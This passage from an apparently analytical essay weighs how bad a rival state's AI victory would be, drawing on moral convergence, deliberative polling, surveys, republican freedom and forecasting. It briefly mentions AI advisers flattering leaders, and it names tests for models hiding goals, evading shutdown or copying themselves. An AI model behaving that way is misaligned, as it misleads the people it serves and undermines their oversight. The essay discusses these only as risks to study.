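Even a 24 percent chance that all four claims are true would affect how much risk a person should accept. Person A in the earlier example valued entrenched rule at 0.2 and a liberalized future at 0.9. Suppose A thinks that entrenched rule would turn out as well as a liberalized future if all four claims were true. A's value for entrenched rule then rises to about 0.37. By the earlier formula, the rival's victory is worth 0.8 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.37), or about 0.34 instead of 0.216. The largest risk of catastrophe that A would accept to stop the rival therefore falls from 78 to 66 percent.

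### Why careful people might agree

The philosopher Michael Smith made a well-known argument for convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, a person has a reason to keep a promise if their fully rational self would want them to keep it. Fully rational people have no false beliefs, know all the relevant facts and have coherent desires. Smith pointed out that people who disagree about what someone has reason to do argue as if there were one right answer, which they don't do about ice cream flavors. He concluded that when we talk about reasons, we assume that fully rational people would all want the same thing done in the same circumstances.

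Smith accepted that this assumption could be false, in which case there would be no moral reasons of the kind we take ourselves to have. He was hopeful partly because argument had helped settle some moral disputes that once seemed impossible to resolve, such as the one over slavery.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit hoped for agreement too. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles, and he compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. He also predicted that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. This prediction mattered to him because he believed in moral truths, and thought that deep disagreement under ideal conditions would be a reason to doubt that anyone could know them.

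Parfit's three theories all come from modern Western philosophy, so their agreement is weak evidence that a Confucian and a libertarian would agree. But Smith and Parfit are right that many moral disputes depend on facts. In an example from Forethought, two people disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Some of the disagreement between Beijing and Washington may also come from different predictions. A Chinese official who opposes elections because he expects them to cause chaos might support them if he learned that they wouldn't.

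### Why they might not

The American philosopher David Sobel replied to Smith in "Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?" (1999), arguing that Smith hadn't shown that rational agents' desires would converge. Knowledge and coherence rule out some combinations of desires but seem to leave many others. Suppose one official cares most about social harmony and another about personal freedom. Each could learn everything about both kinds of society and make all their lesser desires consistent with that priority, and it isn't clear why either would have to change it.

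Sharon Street, another American philosopher, argues that what people value depends on their history. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), she points out that natural selection has strongly influenced what people care about, such as the survival of their children. Darwin had written that if people lived under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. In later work, Street discusses an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. His beliefs are true and his desires are perfectly coherent, so on her view he has made no mistake that reflection could correct.

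Street's argument gives more reason to doubt that humans would agree with intelligent bees than to doubt that Chinese people would agree with Americans, because Chinese people and Americans share nearly all of their evolutionary history. Someone could accept everything Street says and still expect human beings to agree with each other.

Forethought doubts even this. People of all sorts now want health and wealth, but largely because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone had plenty of both, they would have to decide what to use them for, and they might disagree. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Their views could move much further apart as they do more, just as two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close after ten meters but far apart after a hundred miles.

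Even people who came to share a moral theory might disagree about which outcomes are best. Two classical utilitarians, who both want the world to contain as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brains or computers produce them most efficiently. Forethought argues that if there are no moral truths, the preferences humans share are far too vague to lead them to the same answer to all these questions. If there are moral truths, people are more likely to agree about them, but the truths could be so strange that few would want to act on them.

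This argument depends on how much agreement we need. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether humanity would achieve nearly the best possible future, and they think only a narrow range of futures are that good. People who fear a rival's victory usually worry about much cruder harms, such as secret police or labor camps. People could quite easily agree to close the camps even if they never agreed on the best use of a galaxy. Convergence is therefore much more likely to prevent such a disaster than to produce a utopia.

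### Asking an AI what people would want

In 2004 the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI could do the reflecting for us, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would predict what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished they were. It would act only where these predicted wishes agreed.

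The proposal assumes that an AI could predict what people would think after changing more than anyone ever has. It also assumes that the predicted wishes would overlap enough for the AI to do something useful, and that its builders would be willing to count everyone's wishes, not just their own.

Yudkowsky considered that last assumption. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes his example of terrorists who build a superintelligence that does what they intend. He suggested that anyone wise enough to succeed at this might also be humble enough to include the whole world in the process. The essay objects that fanatics could steal or adapt other people's methods, and so get the ability without the humility. The Soviet Union, for example, built nuclear weapons without becoming more open-minded. This objection seems right, and it applies to any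 government, since neither Chinese nor American leaders would have to invent the techniques their engineers used.

There is also a problem with asking what someone would want if they were more like the person they wished to be. As *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes, many fanatics wish they were more devout and unwavering, not more rational or compassionate. An AI that faithfully extrapolated their wishes could make them worse.

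### What counts as good reflection

Saying that becoming more devout isn't really reflection depends on a value judgment about how people ought to think. The same difficulty comes up in cases that don't involve fanatics.

A woman in Shanghai might have to decide whether to take a job abroad or stay near her aging parents. One friend advises her to set aside her sense of obligation, because her family taught it to her before she was old enough to question it, and to ask what she would want if she had grown up without it. Another friend says that gratitude lets her see what she owes her parents, so setting it aside would be like covering her ears to judge a piece of music. This friend advises her to spend more time with her parents before deciding.

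Both friends want her to know all the facts and think carefully, but she might go if she follows the first friend's advice and stay if she follows the second's. A psychologist could find out which method leads to which decision, but no experiment could show which is better. The friends disagree about that partly because they already disagree about how much family ties matter.

"People's values would converge under reflection" is therefore not a purely factual claim. It becomes factual once someone specifies the procedure for reflection, as in the prediction that 90 percent of people would agree on some question after a year of reading and discussion. But choosing the procedure is partly a value judgment. Forethought lists some of the choices, including how to resolve conflicts between one's preferences, how much weight to give to intuition or to simple theories, and how far one is willing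 to move from one's present values.

Parfit excluded people under distorting influences, which is sensible if he meant things like fear and self-interest. But someone who treated every disagreement as a sign of distortion would guarantee that all undistorted people agreed, and would learn nothing about whether values converge. The Communist Party could use the same reasoning to conclude that everyone who thinks clearly supports the Party.

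A fairer test would try many procedures for reflection, including some that Confucians, Christians and liberals each consider good. If they all produced roughly the same values, the choice between them wouldn't matter much. If each instead reproduced the values of the people who designed it, there would be much less reason to hope for convergence.

### What surveys show

If the world's values were already converging, we might expect reflection to complete the process, but the evidence that they are converging is mixed. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites a study in which 39 of 53 countries moved toward more independent values, such as self-expression, between 1960 and 2011. It also cites an analysis by Jackson and Medvedev, which found that some cultures seemed to be moving away from such values.

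That analysis, *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (2024), measured how far apart countries were on 40 questions about values. Its data came from the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. The paper reports that by 2022 the variation between countries had risen by 28 percent overall, and by 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. More countries have joined the survey over the years, but the pattern remained when the researchers kept the set of countries fixed.

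These findings are compatible because countries can move in the same direction at different speeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong between 2000 and about 2020, so the gap between them grew by half.

This evidence counts against the hope that prosperity and foreign trade are bringing everyone's values together even without reflection. It doesn't show what people would think after reflection, because schools, governments, religion and money also change values.

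One fear about powerful AI is that people might use it to punish their enemies forever. Some people think this danger would be smaller under Chinese leadership, because most Chinese people are atheists or agnostics and so don't believe in hell. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme, eternal punishment. The researchers counted people as consistent supporters if they agreed that we should create hell, chose "forever" as the length of the punishment, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever.

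By this measure, 11 to 14 percent of people in the United States, Britain and Pakistan were consistent supporters, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The researchers also asked whether people would want a system for such punishment and whether they would create one themselves. Across the three questions, support was about 16 to 19 percent in China and 10 to 14 percent in the United States. If these figures are right, a lack of religious belief doesn't stop people from wanting hell to exist.

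However, there are good reasons to doubt these results. The final sample included only 1,084 of the 3,082 participants, mostly because the rest failed attention checks or gave answers that didn't make sense. In Pakistan, only 13 percent passed. That leaves an average of about 180 people per country, so a gap of five percentage points between China and the United States could easily be chance.

The researchers also recruited the Americans and Britons through one company and everyone else through another, which could explain some of the gap. The choice of company affected who took part. In the United States, 39 percent of the first company's participants were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent of the second's. Before the researchers checked for consistency, 51 to 57 percent of participants in the four countries that used the second company agreed with creating hell, compared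 with 18 to 20 percent of Americans and Britons. This large difference suggests that many people were answering carelessly. But careless answers alone probably don't explain the final results, since someone answering at random would have met all three conditions at most about 4 percent of the time.

The survey is decent evidence that more than a handful of people in each country will endorse something monstrous on a questionnaire, but it does little to show that Chinese people are more vengeful than Americans. It also recorded what people say after a few seconds' thought, with almost no reflection. Testing for convergence would require asking the same people again after weeks of discussion.

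### What happens when people deliberate

Deliberative polling, a method developed by the American political scientist James Fishkin, comes closer to this. Organizers survey a random sample of the public and give the participants balanced briefing material. The participants discuss it in small groups with moderators, question experts, and then take the survey again.

In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together in Texas for a long weekend. Many of them moved toward the other party's position. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 percent. The method has also worked in China. In 2005 the township of Zeguo gathered a random sample of residents to discuss which of 30 building projects to fund. After the discussions the residents gave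 higher priority to sewage treatment, and the local government adopted the projects they ranked highest.

These results show that ordinary people can change their minds when they listen to each other, under either political system. But the participants in Zeguo probably wanted clean water all along and learned something about sewage, and the Republicans in Texas may have learned something about immigrants. Neither poll shows that people would give up their most basic values. Each poll lasted no more than a few days and included participants from only one country.

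Other kinds of discussion can have the opposite effect. Also in 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had groups of people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Each group had people from only one city. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, so their views ended up further apart.

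Participants in both kinds of study exchanged reasons and thought about the issues more than usual. Whether they converged seems to have depended largely on whom they talked to and how the organizers ran the discussion. If so, a ruling party that deliberated only with its own members could reflect for a century and become more certain of its original views.

### Would the winner reflect and act on the result?

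Few governments show interest in finding out whether their values are wrong. Forethought notes that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their views, and ask them how to carry out those views rather than whether to abandon them. Politicians might do the same with superintelligent advisers. If those advisers also tended to flatter, as many AI systems do, a leader might still hold the same opinions after years of apparent reflection, with better arguments for them.

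Reflection can also come too late. A winner might use AI to decide who governs, what people may believe and who controls the resources of space, and make those decisions permanent before thinking much about them.

Even a leader who reached the right conclusion might not act on it. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after countless years of moral reflection you would spend the money on strangers who needed it more, but you would probably buy the present anyway. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that a superintelligent AI might recognize moral truths without choosing to act on them. Acting on the right conclusion could be harder still for a ruling party, because it might require giving up power.

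Wealth makes it easier to afford to act on one's conscience, but it doesn't seem to make people much more likely to do so. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 percent return. This weakens one reason for optimism, which is that a very rich winner could afford to do what it thought was right.

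Many people expect a liberal society to be better at reflecting on its values, because people there can publish unpopular ideas, criticize the government and form movements to change it. The abolition of slavery and the growth of women's rights in the West seem to support this view. Whether a rival regime would permit open debate is part of the earlier prediction about its rule. If it didn't, its leaders would hear fewer objections to their views. Taiwan shares much of mainland China's cultural heritage and is far more liberal, so the advantage probably comes from institutions rather than from anything fixed in Chinese culture.

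However, the historical evidence is weaker than it looks. We judge moral progress by modern Western values, so the societies that produced those values naturally score well. Forethought suggests that if China had had the Industrial Revolution, modern values might be less individualistic, and people might well regard that as progress. Past reforms also owed a lot to people who could protest on their own behalf. Chickens can't protest, and both free countries and China farm them in terrible conditions. Future societies may design digital minds that never complain about how their owners treat them, in which case freedom of speech won't help those minds.

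Open debate probably makes a society better at noticing its mistakes, because many people can disagree with those in power. An American victory would preserve that advantage only if many people could still disagree with the winner. If a few executives or officials controlled the most powerful AI, the future would depend on how well they reflected, and having grown up in a democracy might not make them much better at it.

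### Trading instead of agreeing

People whose values never converge can still make deals, which philosophers call moral trade. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about preventing litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering, both think the world has improved, though neither has changed their mind.

With advanced technology, the gains from compromise could be enormous. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar society, while a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other galaxies that people can reach. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. People could also combine their aims, so that those who value only bliss and those who value mainly wisdom build a society whose members are both blissful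 and wise.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade of this kind is a more realistic route to a very good future than agreement. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. After working through the arguments about convergence and trade, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent.

Rival states could trade more easily if they wanted different things than if each wanted the same thing for itself. Two people who both cared about worship but believed in different gods would have little to offer each other. Similarly, a government that wanted security at home could make a deal with one that wanted influence abroad, but two governments that each wanted to lead the world would find it much harder, even though their aims look more alike.

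*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics are especially hard to bargain with, because they regard compromise as betrayal and often want things incompatible with what everyone else wants. For example, no deal could have satisfied both the Nazis and the Jews. But the paper describes today's largest authoritarian states as more pragmatic than the worst regimes of the past. If China wants only the territory it already claims, other governments can bargain with it.

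Bargaining also allows threats. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't mind it, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Forethought warns that if people carried out even a small share of such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good from trade. The people with the best values might also lose the most, since they would be the least willing to make threats themselves.

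Above all, moral trade requires that more than one side has something to offer. Forethought lists concentrated power among the main obstacles, because a small group of rulers is less likely to include anyone who has the right values and could bargain for them. A state that dominated all the others could take what it wanted without making a deal. Moral trade therefore offers the most hope if winning at AI doesn't bring dominance, but that is also when a rival's victory is least frightening. If winning does bring dominance, people in the losing country, whichever it was, would have to rely on the winner's own reflection.

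## The disagreements that remain when the predictions are agreed

Suppose the rival state wins and keeps its AI under control. It governs the whole world mildly, so people can travel, worship, publish and criticize the government as they like. Everyone is richer than a millionaire is today. But only a small ruling group has any say over who rules or what the laws are, and everyone knows this will never change. If people agree that the rival's victory would bring all this, but only some of them call it a disaster, they have what Stevenson called a disagreement in attitude.

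Some famous objections to a world ruler are predictions that the example rules out. Immanuel Kant preferred separate states, even at some risk of war, to a universal monarchy that would become a "soulless despotism". Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, takes him to mean that a world state would be especially likely to turn despotic. On this reading, its ruler would have less reason to leave people free to trade and learn, because there would be no foreign competitors, and its affairs would be too remote for most people to follow. This objection fails if the ruler is certain to stay mild. A world ruler might even have the advantage of ending war, which Dante expected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*. Someone who cares equally about everyone might therefore prefer the mild ruler's world to the present one, which has both poverty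 and nuclear weapons.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), imagined a despot who governed perfectly. He pointed out that such a ruler would have to be all-seeing, which is less far-fetched with advanced AI than it was then. His main objection was that the subjects would become passive, because people who can't affect public affairs stop thinking about them and come to care about little beyond their private comforts. This is partly a prediction and partly a claim about welfare, and we can set the prediction aside by supposing that people in the mild world stay curious and energetic. Mill also predicted that a despot who allowed free debate would eventually face a hostile majority and have to give in or crush it, but a ruler with a loyal AI army could ignore the majority. He had another objection that would remain even if everyone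 agreed on the predictions, which was that the people would still be "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master", however much liberty they enjoyed.

### A kind master

Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, builds a theory of freedom on the same thought. He calls it republican after the Roman republic, not the American party. Isaiah Berlin had compared free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close one at will. A slave with a kindly master may find every door open, but only while the master allows it. Pettit calls the master's power domination, and thinks it makes the slave unfree even if the master never interferes.

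Laws also restrict people's options, but on Pettit's view they don't dominate people who share equally in controlling the government that makes them. People who dislike a law can then regard it as tough luck rather than the work of a will indifferent to their interests. In the mild world, someone who dislikes a tax can complain about it but has no share in the decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a case close to the mild world, in which an empire leaves a colony almost entirely alone. The colony then wins independence, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom were only the absence of interference, independence would have made the colonists less free, which many people find hard to believe. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

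Someone who thinks only welfare counts can reply that our horror of slavery comes from masters who whip people, sell their children and may turn cruel at any time, so it may be a poor guide to a master who is certain to stay kind. Critics since William Paley in 1785 have argued that non-domination is just another name for security against interference. In the mild world that security is perfect, so if Paley was right, republicans have nothing to complain about. Pettit answers that we should want masters to have less power, not merely better characters. This seems right about marriage, for example. A wife whose husband could legally forbid her to work has a complaint even if he never would, though a much smaller one than a wife whose husband does.

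Philosophers have had the same argument about AI. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people living under a kind superintelligence would be like its pets, because they could never overthrow it. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that by this reasoning we should hope that God doesn't exist. He thinks we should want as much freedom as we can have under a ruler who interferes only for the right reasons, such as to stop humanity from exterminating other civilizations. Luck's reply is good, but it defends only rule by someone with excellent judgment, and the rival's rulers are merely mild.

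Even if the mild world is unfree, it might not be a disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats non-domination as one good among others, and a person could think that ending war and poverty was worth losing it. Someone who calls the mild world a disaster on republican grounds has to think non-domination matters more than nearly everything else.

A committed republican could consistently say that a rival's victory would be as bad as losing control of AI, at least if the AI that escaped control was kind. In both cases people would live forever under a master they couldn't remove. But the same argument counts against a victory by the home state. If the United States ruled the world, about 96 percent of people would have no vote for the ruler. That is slightly better than a world in which almost nobody has a vote, but it gives a republican much less reason to want an American winner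 than to want no winner.

### Loyalty to one's own country

An American might accept that a mild Chinese ruler and a mild American one would govern in exactly the same way, and that nobody could remove either, yet still call only rule by the Chinese one a disaster. The likely reason is loyalty to the United States, which a Brazilian would not share.

Loyalty may be justified. Most people think a father may save his own drowning child before a stranger's. In "Is Patriotism a Virtue?" (1984), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took seriously the view that people owe something similar to their country, because they learned what morality is within a particular community. If that community stopped governing itself, a project that many generations had worked on would end, even if everyone alive was comfortable.

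Philosophers disagree similarly about what was wrong with colonialism. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, describes an instrumentalist theory on which colonial powers had to leave because they governed unjustly. On that theory, nobody could object to a mild ruler just for being foreign. Moore (2016) distinguishes views on which foreign rule was unjust in itself from the view that colonialism was unjust only because of features it could have lacked.

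Patriots in every country can appeal to loyalty. A Chinese patriot has just as good a reason to fear an American victory, so loyalty can show that a rival's victory would be bad for one's own country but not that it would be bad for the world. It also matters what the patriot is loyal to. In the mild world, the patriot's fellow citizens are safe and rich but have lost their independence. That is a real loss, but it is hard to see how it could justify risking the lives of billions of foreigners who don't share it.

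### Racing for the nation and racing for the world

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish two reasons a state might race to build AGI: because winning is in its own interest, or because its victory would be much better for the world. They consider the second claim more demanding, since it has to take everyone's interests into account, and they argue against both. People who agree on every prediction can still disagree about racing if some judge it by their own state's interest and others by what is better for the world.

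In an invented example, the home state can race or hold back, and whichever state wins will rule the world mildly. A patriot and a person who cares equally about everyone both value a catastrophe at 0 and a home victory at 1. The patriot values the rival's victory at 0.8, because the home state would lose its independence, while the other person values it at 1.

| Choice | Home state wins | Rival wins | Catastrophe | Value to the patriot | Value to the impartial person |
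|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Hold back | 0% | 97% | 3% | 0.78 | 0.97 |

With these chances, racing is the better choice for anyone who values the rival's victory at less than about 0.91, so the patriot should race and the impartial person should hold back.

The two approaches also differ in whose deaths they count. A 1 percent risk of human extinction amounts to about 82 million expected deaths, about 3.4 million of them American. A US government that considers only its own citizens ignores 96 percent of those expected deaths.

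Concern for the world can also favor racing when self-interest doesn't. If Fearon is right that a Chinese lead would threaten Taiwan much more than it would threaten the nuclear-armed United States, a self-interested American government might decide that racing wasn't worth the danger, while a government that cared about the Taiwanese might race to protect them.

A state's interests can also differ from its citizens' interests. Katzke and Futerman note that the usual case for racing assumes that states put their own survival and security first. By that standard, the home state in the mild world has lost almost everything, because it is no longer independent, even though its former citizens are thriving. When officials call a rival's AI an existential threat, it can be unclear whether they mean a threat to the existence of the state or of the people in it.

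### Extinction or survival under a master

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave out of their calculations the possibility that extinction would be much worse than a rival's dominance, but note that including it would strengthen the case against racing. Parfit gives one argument that extinction is much worse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

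People who reject Parfit's argument often say that nobody is harmed by never being born, but they still have to count the deaths of everyone alive. They could prefer extinction to the mild world only if they thought life without political freedom was not worth living. That is very hard to believe, since most people in history lived under rulers they couldn't remove and had much harder lives than anyone in the mild world. If those lives were worth living, the lives of the mild ruler's subjects would be too.

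Two people could agree about every fact of life under harsh permanent rule and still disagree about whether it would be better for humanity to die out. Many people think it is bad to create a miserable life but not bad to fail to create a happy one. On that view, a future in which billions of people suffer in every generation could be worse than no future, even if many others lived well. Someone who also counted happy lives in the world's favor might want it to continue, provided that enough people in it were happy.

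Someone can also call the mild world a disaster because of what humanity would miss. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite MacAskill's word "mistopia" for a future that is permanently much worse than it could have been. Suppose the home state's victory would achieve 10 percent of what is possible, and the mild ruler's only 2 percent. The rival's victory would then be worth a fifth as much, even though nobody in the mild world is suffering. That is an enmity of 0.8, slightly higher than person A's in the earlier example. But this judgment depends on the prediction that the home state would use the future better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that recklessly building AGI could lock in the wrong values, so racing might cause the same loss whoever won.

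### Risks that cannot be undone

Two people can agree on the chances and on the value of every outcome and still make different choices, because they feel differently about risk. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the American philosopher Lara Buchak argued that a rational person may give bad possibilities more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. For a gamble with two outcomes, her formula is

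worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

where p is the chance of the best outcome and r reflects the person's attitude to risk. Someone who simply averages uses r(p) = p. A cautious person might use p².

Suppose racing brings a 90 percent chance of a home victory, worth 1, and a 10 percent chance of extinction, worth 0. Holding back brings the mild ruler for certain, which both people value at 0.85. The person who averages the outcomes values racing at 0.9 and chooses to race, while the cautious person values it at 0.81 and accepts the mild ruler.

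There is a good case for caution, since humanity can't repeat the gamble and let the wins make up for the losses. But caution can go too far. Someone who considered only the worst outcome would refuse to accept a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction even to prevent centuries of torture. A government also takes the risk on behalf of other people, many of whom may be more or less cautious than its leaders.

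Caution also doesn't always favor holding back. A very cautious person might race if they thought there was some chance that the rival would rule brutally forever, and that this would be worse than extinction. One reason to be more careful about extinction is that it can't be undone, while a forecast that a regime will last forever could be wrong.

### Removing one fact at a time

Changing one fact about the mild world shows which values depend on which predictions.

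| Fact removed | Who has more reason to object | Who has less |
|---|---|---|
| The rival controls its AI | Everyone | Nobody |
| Its rule is mild | People who care about welfare, and some who would now prefer extinction | Nobody |
| Its rule is permanent | People who fear a harsher successor | Republicans, and people who care most about the distant future |
| It rules the whole world | Nobody, unless the remaining states fight | Patriots, and republicans outside the rival state |
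| Everyone is rich | People who care about welfare, especially the welfare of the poor | Nobody |

Whether a temporary despotism is better than a permanent one depends on what follows it. Chiu and Taylor explain in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* that Mill sometimes supported an enlightened despot who prepared people to govern themselves. A republican could reluctantly tolerate such a ruler for a generation. But Mill also blamed the mild rule of Augustus for leaving the Romans too docile to resist the cruel Tiberius. Someone who expects a successor like Tiberius might prefer that the mild ruler stay forever.

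Even if the rival doesn't rule the whole world, a republican who cares about people everywhere would still object to its power over its own population. But the rival wouldn't need to win at AI to keep that power.

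## Which of the claims evidence could settle

Most people who disagree about how bad a rival's AI victory would be do so because they expect different consequences. Evidence could in principle show whose predictions are wrong, though people who agree on the consequences can still disagree about how bad they are. A government that must decide soon whether to race also needs the evidence to arrive in time and to persuade people who doubted the predictions.

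A claim is resolvable if obtainable evidence could bring the people who dispute it close to agreement before they make the decision that depends on it. It has to pass four tests:

1. The disputants can state it so precisely that they would all recognize the same events as making it true or false.
2. Someone has made, or could make, observations that are more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.
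3. These observations arrive before the decision.
4. Both sides agree beforehand on how far each possible result should change their minds.

The step people most often skip is agreeing beforehand on how to read the results. Suppose a Chinese company might publish careful safety tests of its next model. Someone who would dismiss the tests as propaganda, but would also treat silence as proof of negligence, can't learn anything either way. The inconsistency is easier to see with numbers. If a person thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the company is careless, considers publication and silence equally likely, and would raise the figure to 40 percent after silence, then they have to lower it to 20 percent after publication.

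None of the five predictions passes all four tests in the form people usually give it, though parts of several do.

| Prediction | Can people state it precisely? | Are there observations? | Would they come in time? | Could both sides agree on how to read them? | Most informative obtainable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's AI would escape control more readily than the home state's | Yes | Yes, of today's companies and models | Yes | Probably | The same outside testers examining both countries' models and incident records |
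| Winning would bring dominance | Yes | Only of steps on the way | Not for lasting dominance | With difficulty | How fast followers catch up as AI speeds up its own development |
| The regime would keep or tighten its hold | Yes, for elections, courts and prisoners | Yes, of past regimes and present policing | Partly | With difficulty, since AI may make the past a poor guide | Whether AI replaces police and soldiers, and what happens to dissent where it does |
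| The winner would keep most of the gains | Yes, as a share of income | Yes, of past aid and present export rules | Partly | Probably | Whether either state hands over assets it couldn't easily take back |
| Values would stay different under reflection | Only for a chosen way of reflecting | A few short experiments | Possibly | Only if they agree on what counts as good reflection | Long discussions in mixed Chinese and American groups, run in several ways |

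### How far the evidence reaches

Safety practices and model behavior are the easiest things to measure. If the companies gave them access, testers could settle within a year whether Chinese companies now take fewer precautions than American ones. The tests need work, since Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often off target. Even perfect tests would describe only existing models, but repeating them every year would at least show whether the gap between the two countries was growing or closing.

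Predictions about regime change and sharing depend on historical comparison, but more historical evidence won't help much if AI ends rulers' need for other people's cooperation. It would be more useful to watch for signs that this need is shrinking, such as an army letting AI carry out orders that soldiers could once refuse. Outsiders could see this happen well before anyone won.

Only the event itself would show whether a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. The few inhabitants of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have kept the modern world out with Stone Age tools, though Mateusz concedes that nobody has much to gain from subduing them. These cases show that a much stronger state cannot always get its way,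 but they are poor evidence about superintelligence.

Observers can watch for signs that AI is becoming concentrated in fewer hands. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey in which more than 60 percent of experts expected concentration if a government nationalized a leading laboratory or a serious accident occurred. More than 65 percent expected AI to spread if someone released a major open-source model or poorer countries pooled their computing power. The experts had little confidence in their own forecasts for 2035, and knowing who has the best AI would not settle who could dominate whom.

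A single probability can hide this sort of ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains the problem with a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star and two don't, but you haven't seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. "About 40 percent" is a reasonable guess, but it sounds the same as an estimate based on a thousand rolls. For lasting dominance, it would be more honest to give a wide range and say which observations would narrow it.

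The claim that people would converge after good reflection is partly a value judgment, so people would have to agree on what counts as good reflection before testing it. If mixed groups of Chinese and American participants then deliberated for a year in the agreed way and ended up further apart, anyone who had predicted convergence would have to consider it less likely.

### Two vague claims as forecasting questions

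"China doesn't take the control of AI seriously" is too vague to test. Forecasters could instead predict whether, by December 31, 2028, at least two of the three leading Chinese developers will have published an outside evaluator's tests for loss of control, carried out before they released their best model. The organizers would name a public ranking now and use it to pick the three developers on January 1, 2028. Tests would count if they looked for a model hiding its goals, evading shutdown or copying itself to other computers, and if the company couldn't veto the results. Each side would choose one judge for doubtful cases, and those two would choose a third. Forecasters would answer the same question about the three leading American developers.

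This question leaves out a lot, since a company could publish excellent tests and ignore the results. But it is fairly easy to answer, and doing so would take about two years.

The claim that AI will make authoritarian rule permanent is harder to settle, because however long a regime lasts, it could still fall later. Forecasters can still predict an early sign, such as whether Freedom House, which gave China 9 points out of 100 in 2025, will give it at least 20 in any annual report published by December 31, 2036. A similar question for the United States might be whether it scores below 70 in any of those reports. A score of 20 for China would be evidence that the regime had loosened its rule, though the country would still be a dictatorship.

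The Forecasting Research Institute has turned a similar fear into a question with a date. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveys AI experts on how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. China and Russia are authoritarian now. The median expert expected little change overall, but saw a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight, all democracies, would become authoritarian if AI progressed rapidly. The United States is one of the eight, so the forecast covers the home state as well as the rival.

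Forecasters have to name a democracy index in advance. The indices disagree, so someone who picked one afterward could claim to have been right whatever happened. According to Democracy Without Borders, the Economist Intelligence Unit found that democracy had stabilized in 2025, while Freedom House reported a twentieth year of decline in freedom. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, put democracy back at about its 1978 level.

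Precise wording can also exclude events that people care about. FRI's experts gave a 50 percent chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Soon after they answered, the US government issued its order against Anthropic's Fable 5. The order didn't count because the model was already public. Many people would say the government had done what the forecasters were trying to predict.

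### Forecasts that depend on a victory

Neither of these questions about China is conditional on its winning, although the original fear was about what China would do if it won. One could instead ask how likely China is to reach 20 points if it takes the lead in AI, then compare that forecast with the one for if it doesn't, and treat the difference as the effect of winning.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why a forecast of what will happen if a policy is adopted may not measure the policy's effect. Suppose forecasters predict COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. They might expect more deaths with the mandate, even if they are sure that masks save lives, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives a similar example. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but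 they are also richer and thinner and smoke less, so a forecast that they will live longer doesn't mean that taking vitamin D would help anyone.

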